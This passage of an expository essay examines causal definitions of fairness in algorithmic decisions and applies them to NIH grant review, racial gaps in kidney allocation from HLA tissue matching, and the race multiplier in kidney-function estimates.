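P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

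for all values p and p′ of the proxy P. The term do(P = p) means that someone sets the proxy to p and leaves everything that doesn't depend on it alone. This differs from looking up the patients who already have the value p, since they may differ from other patients in many ways.

Removing an unwanted influence can require information that a cautious developer would delete, such as a patient's sex. Suppose the clinic's software predicts need partly from past clinic visits, which depend on both severity and sex. Dropping visits from the model removes the influence of sex but also loses their information about severity. If the software also uses each patient's sex, it can subtract the part of the visit count that is due to sex and keep the rest. Kilbertus and colleagues show that without the protected attribute, a model generally cannot remove the unresolved influence without losing some of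 the accepted influence.

### Two graphs, one set of records

They also prove that no observational criterion can, in general, determine whether the most accurate possible predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even if everyone already agrees on which variables are resolving. Observational criteria, which include demographic parity, error-rate parity and conditional parity, are those an auditor can calculate from records alone, without knowing what caused what.

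The proof uses two graphs that produce identical data. In this version, which uses invented medical labels, patients belong to one of two groups, coded +1 and −1, and some have a lung disease. The records give each patient's group, diagnosis, scan reading and blood reading. The scan reading always equals the blood reading plus the group code.

In the first graph, group membership affects lung damage, which the scan measures, and the damage causes the disease. The blood reading reflects the damage, but group membership also shifts the reading. The best risk score is then the scan reading alone.

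In the second graph, group membership affects the disease by some other route. The disease causes inflammation, which the blood test measures. The scan picks up this inflammation plus a harmless difference between the groups. The best risk score is now the blood reading plus the group code, because the disease is more common in group +1.

Two patients both have a blood reading of 0.5. The one in group +1 has a scan reading of 1.5 and a 95 percent chance of having the disease, while the one in group −1 has a scan reading of −0.5 and a 27 percent chance. These and all other figures in the records are the same under both graphs. If doctors accept the scan reading as a resolving variable, the score has no unresolved discrimination under the first graph, because group membership affects it only through the scan. Under the second graph, the score does have unresolved discrimination, because it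 includes an explicit adjustment for group that bypasses the scan.

The two graphs produce identical data only because of an exact coincidence in the numbers. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that data can reveal unresolved discrimination under standard assumptions that exclude such coincidences, but they argue that these coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors. Medical knowledge could also help decide between the graphs. If a treatment that repaired lung damage also prevented the disease, that would support the first graph.

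### Judging paths instead of variables

A single variable can carry both legitimate and illegitimate influences. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give an example from college admissions. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their preparation for college, and preparation affects their test scores. Opportunities also affect scores directly, for example through test coaching. An admissions committee might accept the influence that runs through preparation and reject the influence of coaching, but both reach the committee through the same test score.

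Under path-specific fairness, an analyst therefore labels each causal path as allowed or forbidden. The analyst calculates each applicant's score and decision from the applicant's actual race, then recalculates opportunities as if the applicant's race were different and passes the new value along the forbidden path only, leaving preparation unchanged. The policy is fair in this sense if the average decision stays the same. Counterfactual fairness, the strictest version, forbids every path. Kilbertus and colleagues find judging each path separately tedious, and think that resolving variables and proxies cover most situations.

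The computer scientists Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim connect causal paths with the legal idea of business necessity. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), they divide a group difference among the mechanisms that produce it and count as discriminatory any part produced by a mechanism that business necessity does not cover. Their standard graph has three routes from a protected attribute to an outcome. The direct effect runs from the attribute straight to the outcome. The indirect effect runs through consequences of the attribute, such as chronic illness. The spurious effect comes from factors merely associated with the attribute, such as age.

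The analyst lists the causal routes that business necessity covers, and any other route must contribute nothing to the decision. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes weak from strong necessity. Suppose a model rates every woman's need at 49 percent and every man's at 51, and a hospital treats everyone above 50. The cut-off turns a two-point gap in scores into a 100-point gap in treatment rates. Weak necessity allows a route to influence the score but not to contribute to the extra gap that the cut-off creates, while strong necessity allows both.

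If the list of accepted routes is empty, the method requires demographic parity. If it contains every route, the method requires predictive parity, a close relative of calibration. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) therefore treats the two measures as ends of a spectrum, so the technical dispute between them becomes a choice about which routes to accept. The legal term "business necessity" is a little misleading here, because an analyst can put a route on the list without proving that it is necessary, as an employer would have to do in court.

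Even the size of a route's effect can be hard to interpret. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) studied deaths among 1,035,890 intensive-care patients in Australia (38,736 of them Indigenous) and 38,844 at a Boston hospital (4,640 of them African-American). The table shows how many percentage points each route adds to the minority group's death rate relative to the majority's.

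| Route | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious (age, sex and, in Australia, socioeconomic status) | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect (chronic health, diagnosis, severity) | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The total differences between the groups have opposite signs in the two countries, but each causal pathway works in the same direction in both. Minority patients were protected by being younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia, but they arrived with worse chronic health and more often as emergencies.

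The direct effect seems to suggest that belonging to a minority protects patients. The researchers doubt that biology explains this, partly because the two minority populations have such distant ancestry. They found that Indigenous Australians were nearly three times as likely as other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason. They attribute the effect to poor access to primary care, which leaves people with preventable conditions that eventually put them in intensive care but are less often fatal than the conditions of other patients there. If so, the apparent protection results from an injustice outside the hospital.

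### Which grant proposals reach discussion

*Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) studies grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Until January 2025, reviewers gave each proposal for a standard research grant a preliminary overall score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Panels then discussed roughly the better-scoring half, though any panel member without a conflict of interest could add a proposal from the other half. Earlier research had found that the selection of proposals for discussion contributed more than any other step to the funding gap between Black and white scientists.

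The data cover proposals from 2014 to 2016, including all available proposals from Black scientists and a sample of those from white scientists. Panels discussed 56.4 percent of the white scientists' proposals and 43.9 percent of the Black scientists', a gap of about 12 points.

The researchers drew a graph based on knowledge of the review process. In it, race may affect an applicant's degree, career stage and institution, as well as the proposal's review group, its preliminary score and the final choice. As in Jackson's work on blood pressure, they asked how the gap would change if a factor other than race became equal, rather than estimating an effect of race itself. To equalize scores, they gave Black applicants' proposals values drawn from the scores of white applicants of the same gender and ethnicity whose proposals went to the same review group and NIH funding body. They kept the share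 of proposals that each review group discussed fixed, because a proposal can gain a place only if another loses one.

Equalising the scores reduced the gap to 0.1 points, with a 95 percent credible interval from −2.7 to 2.9. The gap changed little when the researchers instead equalised the type of application, the applicants' degrees, career stages and institutions, or the scientific areas and funding bodies. They also used the old data to simulate part of a 2025 reform, under which reviewers no longer grade investigators and their institutions from 1 to 9 and only say whether they see gaps in expertise or resources. The researchers concluded that this change was unlikely to reduce the racial gap substantially.

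The study shows where in the process the gap arises, which helps anyone trying to reduce it. The finding is not very surprising, because panels mostly follow the scores. The study doesn't settle whether the gap is fair. The selection step shows almost no unresolved discrimination if the preliminary score is a resolving variable, but nearly all of the 12 points remain unresolved if it isn't.

Experiments on the scores have given mixed results. In one that Prakash and colleagues cite, hiding applicants' identities halved the difference between the average scores of Black and white scientists. In another, researchers changed only the names on 48 proposals and found little or no effect. Even reviewers who ignore race may pass on earlier disadvantages in their scores, such as weaker networks of co-authors, which the data did not include. The estimate also assumes that no unrecorded aspect of a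 proposal's quality affected both its score and the panel's choice, and nobody can verify that.

### Who labels the graph, and who draws it?

The heart clinic's graph would be the same if the staff thought income was a proper reason for giving or refusing treatment. Calling a variable "resolving" is a moral judgement that the graph does not contain. Kilbertus and colleagues define a resolving variable in terms of what "we accept", and they describe a proxy as a variable downstream of the protected attribute that people choose to label as one. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) likewise describes path-specific fairness as leaving institutions to decide which paths are admissible.

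A defender can reply that a graph narrows the moral question and makes it clearer. People who disagree about whether a 15-point gap is fair might all accept the path through severity and limit their argument to the other 5 points. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that the causal approach also gives people a reason to examine their data more closely and state their assumptions. These are real advantages, but they depend on having roughly the right graph.

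Experts often disagree about the arrows too. In the intensive-care study, Plečko and colleagues treated socioeconomic status as merely associated with being Indigenous. Someone who thinks Australian society makes Indigenous people poorer would add an arrow from Indigenous status to socioeconomic status. The effect of poverty would then be classed as indirect instead of spurious, and an analyst would be more likely to count it as part of an injustice.

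*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that full causal graphs are rarely available. Sun, Zheng and Weinstein (2023), in *A New Causal Decomposition Paradigm towards Health Equity*, criticise several methods for assuming, without checking, that the variables they adjust for are suitable. Adjusting for an unsuitable variable can create a misleading association instead of removing one. Sun and colleagues propose a way to identify suitable variables from the data, although it needs assumptions of its own. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) takes another approach, giving a range of possible values for an effect when the data cannot determine a single one. A wide range may not settle a dispute, but it is better than a precise figure based on a causal graph that many experts reject.

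### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Path-specific methods depend on what would have happened to a person if their race or sex had been different while certain other things stayed the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this approach rests on a misunderstanding of race. The objection is not that changing a person's race is impossible in practice. Experimenters can change the name on a job application, and in the television sketch that gives the article its title, Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to see how people treat him.

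Kohler-Hausmann's objection starts from the view that race is a social construct. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and other practices created the racial categories and gave them their meaning. A name or a skin colour only signals membership in a category. If race also shapes how people interpret someone's other characteristics, two people cannot be identical except for race. Kohler-Hausmann also regards discrimination as a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action. On this view, detecting discrimination requires a theory of fairness as well as a measured effect.

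Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, which means that one causal link could change without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption fails when one thing is part of what another thing is. For example, removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves something that is no longer water, so it can't show how water behaves with less hydrogen. They apply this to the standard graph of Berkeley admissions, in which an arrow runs from sex to choice of department. In their view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means socially, so it is a conceptual mistake to imagine changing that association while sex keeps its present meaning.

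Several philosophers and statisticians have tried to defend causal tests of discrimination. In one experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The statisticians Greiner and Rubin suggest that such experiments change the employer's perception of race. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that perception cannot replace race throughout a causal graph, because earlier discrimination may have kept an applicant from gaining qualifications, and the present employer's perception did not cause that. Weinberger proposes instead that the experiments change a signal of race, and that they can detect some kinds of discrimination even if race is a social construct.

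Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race cannot change by itself but deny that this rules out causal analysis. They compare race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object because it is red, although nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. On their account, race is likewise a higher-level description of many lower-level features, and changing someone's race means changing some of them. The analyst has to state which features make up race. If having attended Howard University, a historically Black institution, is one of them, a test of racial discrimination should vary it. If it is only a qualification, the test should hold it fixed. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that such choices still require moral judgement.

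These replies work best for experiments like the résumé experiment. A hospital that runs a swap test on race and gets a different recommendation has learned something important, whatever race is. The objection is harder to answer when an analyst estimates how race affects treatment through income or education, because differences in income and education may be part of what race means in that society. Prakash and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by changing the scores instead of race, but their method cannot determine how much of the original gap race caused.

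### What a causal criterion can cost

Nilforoshan and colleagues show that once an institution has settled its graph and its labels, a policy that satisfies the resulting criterion will usually serve the institution's own goals badly. In their main example, a college with limited places wants its students to graduate and also wants to admit more people from an under-represented group. The value of admitting an applicant is their chance of graduating, plus a bonus if they belong to that group. Different decision-makers may choose different bonuses, including zero.

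A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of these decision-makers would prefer the same alternative policy with no more places. The researchers prove that almost every policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, counterfactual fairness or certain causal versions of error-rate parity is dominated in this way. They also simulated 100,000 applicants. For each criterion they tested, another policy produced both more graduates and more students from the under-represented group.

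A causal version of error-rate parity illustrates the reason. It requires groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. An efficient policy admits the strongest applicants in each group down to a cut-off, so two groups have two cut-offs. The number of places and the first requirement together determine both cut-offs, so the second requirement can hold only by coincidence.

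Path-specific fairness can be even more restrictive. In the college example, it forces the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test scores. To see why, suppose the invented hospital with 120 courses of a drug forbids a patient's district from influencing treatment in any way, including through lung scars caused by bad housing. Each patient must then have the same chance of treatment as they would have had in the other district.

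Patients with scarred lungs in Hillside would also have had them in Riverside, so scarred patients must have the same chance in both districts. Patients with clear lungs in Riverside would also have had them in Hillside, so they too must have the same chance in both. But some of the scarred patients in Riverside would have had clear lungs in Hillside, and nobody knows which ones. The chance for scarred patients in Riverside must therefore be an average of the chances for clear and scarred lungs. That average can equal the chance for scarred lungs only if both chances are the same, so the hospital has to ignore the scan and hold a lottery.

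If the hospital instead treated 58 patients from Hillside and 62 from Riverside, choosing those with clear lungs first in each group, about 79 would recover. Under the lottery, which treats 60 from each group, 66 would recover.

The result has exceptions. If race changed everyone's test score by the same amount, the college could satisfy path-specific fairness with cut-offs that differed by that amount. Versions of this criterion that compare broader categories of applicants need not lead to a lottery, though they are usually still dominated. A weaker criterion requires only that rejected applicants from each group would have graduated at the same rate, and it can sometimes be efficient. The proof also excludes some unusual distributions, such as those in which many applicants have exactly the same value to the college.

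More importantly, the theorem assumes that decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and disagree only about how much weight to give group membership. It also assumes that they judge a policy only by whom it admits and how those people fare. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to refuse a tenant the drug because of scars that the city caused might still prefer the lottery, but the theorem does not account for that view. The better policy may also need a separate cut-off for each group. If an American public hospital used cut-offs that differed by race, a court might find them unconstitutional, so a policy could be better on every stated goal and still be unlawful.

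## What if the medical criterion is itself in doubt? Tissue matching for kidneys

In the invented hospital, everyone agrees that scarred lungs make the drug less effective, and people disagree only about how the hospital should respond. Conditional parity, risk adjustment and causal graphs all depend on prior agreement about the medical facts. Transplant doctors have had no such agreement about tissue matching for kidneys. American rules gave priority to patients whose tissue resembled the donor's, which sent more kidneys to white patients, and the medical case for that priority weakened as drugs improved.

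The immune system attacks a transplanted kidney, or graft, when it detects unfamiliar proteins on the kidney's cells. The most important of these proteins are the human leukocyte antigens (HLA), and transplant rules have mostly considered three types, called A, B and DR. Each person inherits two antigens of each type, one from each parent, so a donor and a patient can match on up to six. An antigen that the donor has and the patient lacks is a mismatch.

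Matching had a sound basis when doctors adopted it. The earliest successful transplants were between identical twins, who share all their antigens, and the tissue tests of the 1960s predicted fairly well which other relatives could safely donate. The anti-rejection drugs of the time were toxic and not very effective, so a good match was a patient's best protection. It was less clear whether matching would work as well between strangers. The antigens are a proxy for the genes that control the immune response, and a better one within a family than outside it.

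### Why the rules favoured white patients

*Unequal Racial Access to Kidney Transplantation* (Ayres, Dooley and Gaston, 1993) describes the rules of the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit organisation that ran the national system under a federal contract. A kidney from a dead donor went first to any patient in the country who matched on all six antigens. If there was no such patient, it went to the local patient with the most points. Up to 10 of the about 17 available points depended on matching. The patient who had waited longest got one point. A newcomer who matched on a single B or DR antigen could have as many points as someone who matched on none and had waited almost two years.

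Neither rule mentioned race. But white people donated almost 90 percent of the kidneys, while about 34 percent of patients with kidney failure were Black, and antigen frequencies differ between the two groups. The antigen A1 appeared in 23.4 percent of white people and 9.8 percent of Black people, while A23 appeared in 5.6 percent of white people and 22.3 percent of Black people. Certain antigens also tend to occur together, so a Black patient who failed to match a white donor on one was more likely to fail on others. In an Illinois study, white patients made up 52 percent of the waiting list but 72 percent of those who matched a donated kidney on at least four antigens. Of the first 123 kidneys that UNOS shared nationally because of a full match, two went to Black patients.

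In 1988, 7.2 percent of white dialysis patients received a kidney from a dead donor, compared with 4.0 percent of Black patients. Among those who got a first transplant, the average wait was 7.6 months for white patients and 13.9 months for Black patients. Tissue matching was only one cause of these differences. The frequency of blood groups also differs by race, and doctors were less likely to put Black patients on the waiting list. Some people hoped to close the gap by recruiting more Black donors, but Ayres and colleagues calculated that Black donation would have to rise to five times its existing rate before the racial makeup of donors resembled that of the waiting list. Even that might not be enough, because antigens are more varied among Black people, which makes good matches rarer.

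### The case against partial matching

Ayres and colleagues, two law professors and a kidney specialist, accepted that a full match helped. One year after the operation, 87 percent of fully matched kidneys were still working, compared with 76 percent of the same donors' other kidneys, which had gone to different patients. Differences in the donors' health therefore cannot explain the result.

The evidence for partial matches was much weaker. Several studies found little or no benefit once there was even one mismatch, and most found none for Black recipients. Meanwhile, cyclosporine, introduced in the United States in 1983, had greatly raised survival for all patients. In 1987 the University of Alabama began adding a fourth drug to the usual three. One-year graft survival among its Black patients was 76 percent with four drugs and 54 percent with three, while white patients did about equally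 well on either (73 and 74 percent). With the fourth drug, matching made no difference to Black patients and very little to white ones.

These results came from a single hospital, where Gaston worked. In a larger registry at the University of California, Los Angeles, kidneys without A or B mismatches still had a half-life of 9.4 years, compared with 7.2 years for others. The article therefore called its medical conclusion tentative and relied heavily on the burden of proof. Some grafts might fail sooner if UNOS dropped the points for partial matches, though nobody could say how many, but Black patients would almost certainly continue to wait longer if it kept them.

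Ayres and colleagues also argued that graft survival had never been the only aim. Transplants failed more often in Black patients than in white patients with equally good matches, so a system designed only to maximize graft survival would offer Black patients a kidney only when no white patient could use it, which hardly anyone would accept. UNOS had already put fairness before survival in two of its rules. It reserved most blood group O kidneys for group O patients, who can take no others, and it gave four points to patients whose antibodies would attack most donors' tissue, although their transplants were more likely to fail. Ayres and colleagues thought it inconsistent to make allowances for these patients but not for those with rare antigens. They proposed new rules, which the table compares with the old ones.

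| Ground for priority | UNOS points in 1992 | Proposed points |
|---|---|---|
| No mismatches | 10 (and first claim nationally) | First claim nationally |
| One mismatch | 3 to 7 | 7 |
| Two or more mismatches | 0 to 7 | 0 |
| Longest wait on the list | 1 | 2 |
| Each year of waiting | 0.5 | 1 |
| Antibodies against over 80 percent of donors | 4 | 4 |
| Rare antigens | 0 | 4 |

The proposal doesn't use race, although many of the points for rare antigens would go to Black patients. It was also meant to serve as the less discriminatory alternative in a disparate-impact claim under Title VI, but such claims have since become effectively unavailable.

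### Is a good match a medical necessity?

Ayres repeated the argument in a 2001 book and a later conference paper. The economists Bornholz and Heckman replied in *Measuring Disparate Impacts and Extending Disparate Impact Doctrine to Organ Transplantation* (2004) that he took the idea of disparate impact from employment law but left out an adequate equivalent of business necessity. They argue that the comparable standard for transplants is medical benefit, and that a well-matched kidney tends to last longer with less medication. They write that Ayres's alternative "trades medically beneficial outcomes for a decrease in disparate impacts".

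They suggest ranking possible transplants by the days of useful, pain-free life each would provide, then working down the list until the kidneys run out. If the last Black patient to receive a kidney benefits as much as the last white patient to receive one, the system does not discriminate, even if white patients receive more kidneys overall. It would discriminate if it turned away well-matched Black patients while giving badly matched kidneys to white patients. They add that dialysis works better for Black patients than for white patients, so Black patients may gain less by switching from dialysis to a transplant.

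The two sides also disagree about the statistics. Ayres would not adjust for partial matching, to avoid included-variable bias. Bornholz and Heckman answer that an analysis without this adjustment can show that a gap exists but not whether it is justified. They are right, but adjusting for partial matching would not settle the question either, because it would treat every point UNOS gave for matching as medically justified, which is what the two sides disagree about.

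Ayres also wanted to keep the priority for full matches, so the two sides are closer on that point than they sound. On partial matches, the reply assumes a benefit that the 1993 article had questioned. If a kidney with four mismatches lasts as long as one with three, ignoring the difference harms nobody's health. If it fails slightly sooner, there is a trade-off, and Bornholz and Heckman fairly complain that Ayres offers no principle for deciding how much survival to give up. But they acknowledge that if one group has much poorer matches, the best allocation by their own measure could give every kidney to the other group, a result the 1993 article had already called unacceptable.

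Their more practical objection is that a policy relying on drugs in place of matching works only if patients can get the drugs after the operation. They report that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, paid for these drugs for only two years, and they claim that the rule change therefore led to more deaths among Black patients. They cite no data for this, but the risk is plausible. They would rather see money spent on preventing kidney failure and on research into better ways to match Black patients.

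### What happened after May 2003

UNOS had already reduced the weight of matching in 1995. In May 2003 it stopped giving priority for HLA-B matches, but it kept first priority for patients with no mismatches and some points for HLA-DR matches.

*Effect of changing the priority for HLA matching* (Roberts, Wolfe and colleagues, 2004), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* nine months later, gave the main forecast of the effects. UNOS had asked for the study to inform its decision, and its kidney committee saw the results before publication, according to California Healthline's *Revision to Organ Donor Match Criteria*. The researchers used records of more than 70,000 people on the waiting list between 1994 and 1997, according to HealthDay. They predicted that white patients would receive 4 percent fewer transplants, or 166 fewer a year, that minority patients would receive 6.3 percent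 more, and that graft failures would rise by 2 percent. Clive Callender, a campaigner for minority organ donation, told CBS News that he had fought for years to change what he considered a discriminatory process.

*Transplanting kidneys without points for HLA-B matching* (Ashby, Port and colleagues, 2011) compared the six years after the change with the six years before it. Transplants increased by 40 percent for minority patients and by 8 percent for white patients, and two-year graft survival did not fall. The predicted fall in transplants for white patients did not happen, because the total number of kidneys grew. The ratio of minority to white transplants rose by about 30 percent, while the forecast implied a rise of about 11 percent. Either the forecast underestimated the effect of the change, or other changes also helped minority patients.

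The survival result is reassuring, but drugs and care may have improved over the same years and hidden a small loss from poorer matching. Two years is also short compared with how long a transplanted kidney can last, and too short to test the warning from Bornholz and Heckman about patients who lose their drug coverage after two years.

A second study, by Erin Hall and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, measured how quickly patients on the waiting list received a kidney. People have quoted its results in two ways that seem to conflict. One is that the gap between Black and white patients fell from 37 to 19 percent, and the other is that the change reduced the disparity by 23 percent. (The study uses "disparity" for the gap that remains after statistical adjustment.) The figures come from different periods and different calculations:

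- Before the change, Black patients received kidneys at a rate 37 percent below that of white patients. The early version reported in The Hospitalist's *Kidney Transplants to Black Patients Remain Low Despite HLA-B Elimination* put this at 38 percent.
- From May 2003 to 2009, their rate was 23 percent lower. In 2006 to 2009 alone, after the system had had time to settle, it was 19 percent lower.
- The "23 percent reduction" compares two ratios. Black patients' rate rose from 63 percent of the white rate to 77 percent of it, and 0.77 is between 22 and 23 percent more than 0.63.

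The Hospitalist describes the gap's drop from 38 to 23 percent as a relative decline of 23 percent, but the relative decline is about 39 percent. The 23 percent it reports matches the size of the remaining gap only by coincidence. By 2006 to 2009, the gap had roughly halved.

The study also adjusted for insurance and education, so on the broad reading of the Institute of Medicine's definition its figures may understate the problem. According to Scientific American's *Racial Gap in Kidney Transplants Combated by Policy Changes*, a later analysis of almost 200,000 patients found that Black and white patients on the waiting list were receiving kidneys at equal rates by 2010. The article warns that fewer Black patients may reach the list at all, which changing the matching points cannot correct.

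By then, the medical argument of 1993 looked stronger. *Diminishing significance of HLA matching in kidney transplantation* (Su, Zenios and colleagues, 2004) examined the declining importance of matching in 33,443 recipients. Dorry Segev, the senior author of the Johns Hopkins study, told Urology Times that with better drugs, matching "isn't as important as it once was". It had been reasonable for UNOS to reward matching when it had few other options, but the rule had since lost some of its medical justification.

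Poor matching may still harm a patient much later, because a failed graft often leaves antibodies that make a second donor harder to find. According to *Racial and immunologic disparities impact access to kidney rewaitlisting and retransplantation* (2026), Black patients with antibodies against more than 80 percent of donors receive another kidney from a deceased donor at a rate 35 percent lower than that of equally sensitised white patients.

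### The priority for a perfect match

The priority defended in the 1993 article is now in doubt too. Keith and Lessmann (2026), in *Should the Current Zero HLA ABDR-Mismatch Priority in Kidney Allocation System Continue?*, studied 122,951 American transplants between December 2014 and February 2024. The next table compares the recipients who had no mismatches, about 5 percent, with the rest. The survival figures are adjusted for factors such as age, kidney quality and time on dialysis.

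| | No mismatches | One or more mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| White recipients | 63.7% | 33.4% |
| Black recipients | 10.6% | 36.6% |
| Latino recipients | 21.0% | 19.8% |
| Asian recipients | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Median time on dialysis before transplant | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Grafts surviving at seven years | 67% | 65% |
| Patients surviving at seven years | 78% | 78% |

In the early data, a full match gave an advantage of about 11 percentage points after one year. In the newer study, the advantage was 2 points after seven years, and there was no difference in how long patients lived. The methods differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the benefit now seems much smaller.

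A small benefit can still justify a rule if the rule does little harm. Keith and Lessmann estimate that the priority prevented about 125 graft failures among its 6,228 recipients. They think about half of those failures would have been deaths, which leaves about 63 patients who might have needed another transplant. If those 6,228 kidneys had gone to the same mix of patients as all the other kidneys, Black patients would have received about 1,600 more of them, or about 13 for each graft failure prevented. The priority also overrode the protection for blood group O patients, sending 1,441 group O kidneys to patients with other blood groups.

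These kidneys would have helped someone under either rule, so the figure of 1,600 does not mean that 1,600 lives were lost. But longer waits do harm. Patients who had spent more than ten years on dialysis were about twice as likely to lose the graft, at any given time, as those who had a transplant before starting dialysis. Keith and Lessmann argue that the priority may therefore harm the patients it delays more than it benefits those it helps, although they don't calculate the net effect. They want to abolish the priority, which they compare to a lottery where the chance of winning depends on how common a patient's antigens are among donors.

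One possible defence of tissue matching was that a full match might help minority patients most, since they more often have trouble getting drugs after a transplant. Caldwell, Parvathinathan and colleagues (2024), in *Immunologic Benefits of 0-antigen Mismatched Transplants*, tested this on American transplants from 2007 to 2016 and found no extra benefit for minority patients. A full match may still help Black patients, but it gives them no special advantage to offset how rarely they get one.

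American officials are considering a system that would give every patient a single continuous score. The published models give no priority to a full match but still give points for matching on DR. A patient with no DR mismatch gets one point, while a year of waiting earns only a tenth of a point. A patient with a poor DR match would therefore need ten extra years on the list to make up the difference. Keith and Lessmann object that a year of waiting and a DR match have nearly the same effect on graft survival.

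### British rules and better measurement

The British system gives the most weight to DR. In *HLA-DR Matching in Kidney Transplantation*, Ali, Briggs and Krishnan (2026) analysed 25,094 British transplants from 2008 to 2020, in which about 94 percent of the donors were white. One DR mismatch raised the rate of graft failure by about 12 percent overall and by 41 percent among Asian recipients, but they found no clear benefit from matching among Black recipients. They suspect that the standard tests are too coarse, so a Black patient and a white donor who appear to match may still differ in ways the immune system detects.

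The finding about Black patients is uncertain because it is based on only 2,056 people. For two DR mismatches, the estimate ranges from a 57 percent lower rate of failure to an 11 percent higher one. There is therefore little evidence for making Black patients wait longer for a match, although this does not prove that matching is useless to them.

Ali and colleagues suggest scoring matches differently by ethnicity, which would put a patient's ethnic group directly into the allocation formula. Some of their examples could also harm the patients they are meant to help. To steer better matches towards Black and Asian patients, they would deduct points from these patients for kidneys with two mismatches on A or B. But they found no significant effect of A or B mismatches in either group, and 45 percent of the Black recipients had two A mismatches. Unless enough better-matched kidneys became available,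 the deductions would push these patients further down the list. The researchers present the changes as ideas that need testing by simulation first.

Others want to measure compatibility more precisely, as Bornholz and Heckman recommended. *Balancing Equity and Human Leukocyte Antigen Matching in Deceased Donor Kidney Allocation* (Mankowski, 2024) examines matching on eplets, the small patches of an antigen that antibodies recognise. Two different antigens can share many eplets, so a patient with rare antigens may be more compatible with a donor than the usual count of mismatched antigens suggests. According to Keith and Lessmann, eplet matching seems to reduce but not remove the racial gap.

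*Improving Access to HLA-Matched Kidney Transplants for African American Patients* (2022) uses another finer measure, which scores how strongly a patient's immune system is likely to react to a kidney. Only 0.7 percent of Black recipients currently get a kidney with the best possible score, compared with 8.1 percent of white recipients. In a simulation that gave Black patients first choice, 3.2 percent of Black recipients got one.

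## When may a medical formula use race or sex directly?

The formula that determined when a patient could start waiting for a transplant used race directly, unlike the points for tissue matching, which kept many Black patients waiting without mentioning race. For years, American laboratories multiplied their estimate of kidney function by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A term that changes a formula's result according to the patient's recorded race is called a race adjustment. Few medical formulas have one. Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, examined 690 decision tools on MDCalc, a website for clinicians, and found race or ethnicity in only 13. But the kidney formula alone affected millions of people, and researchers still disagree about whether removing race always helps.

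### How an estimate of 18 became 21

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate, the millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for a standard body size. Measuring it directly requires giving the patient a tracer and collecting timed samples, so laboratories usually estimate it. The estimate, called the eGFR, is based on the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles release and kidneys remove. A high creatinine level suggests failing kidneys, but large muscles or a high-protein diet can also raise it.

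American patients can join the transplant waiting list before they start dialysis if their estimated kidney filtration rate has fallen to about 20. Suppose a white man and a Black man of the same age have the same creatinine level, and the equation gives 18 for both before any adjustment for race. The white man qualifies. For the Black man, the laboratory would have reported 18 × 1.159, or 20.9, and he would not have qualified. His unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 17.3 before the reported figure reached 20.

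*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the race multiplier to a 1999 equation developed from a study of diet and kidney disease. Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than white participants with the same measured kidney function, age and sex, so the developers multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.21. The developers suggested that Black people have more muscle, but the studies they cited had unrepresentative samples and no validated way of measuring muscle. A 2009 equation based on more data lowered the multiplier to 1.159. At the same creatinine level, age and sex, its Black participants had measured kidney function 15.9 percent higher on average.

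The multiplier therefore described a real pattern in the data behind it, but the pattern did not hold everywhere. Many of the Black participants came from a single study of people with high blood pressure. That study excluded people with diabetes, and nearly half its participants had annual incomes below $15,000. When researchers tried the equation on African patients and on people of African descent in Europe, the multiplier made the equation's estimates less accurate.

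It also worked badly near the threshold of 20. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) compared estimates with direct measurements in 311 Black Americans with kidney disease. The table shows the average error of the 2009 equation.

| Measured kidney function | Error with the multiplier | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
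| 15 to 20 | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| 20 to 25 | +5.1 | +1.3 |
| 25 to 30 | +2.8 | −1.4 |
| 30 to 35 | +3.7 | −1.3 |
| 35 to 40 | +3.7 | −1.9 |
| 40 to 45 | −0.1 | −5.9 |

With the multiplier, the equation was right on average for people whose measured function was 40 to 45, but it overestimated function by about five points in people close to needing a transplant. Zelnick and colleagues also applied both versions to the yearly blood tests of 1,616 Black patients. The median time to an estimate below 20 was 13.9 years with the multiplier and 12.0 years without it.

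### Two ways to take race out

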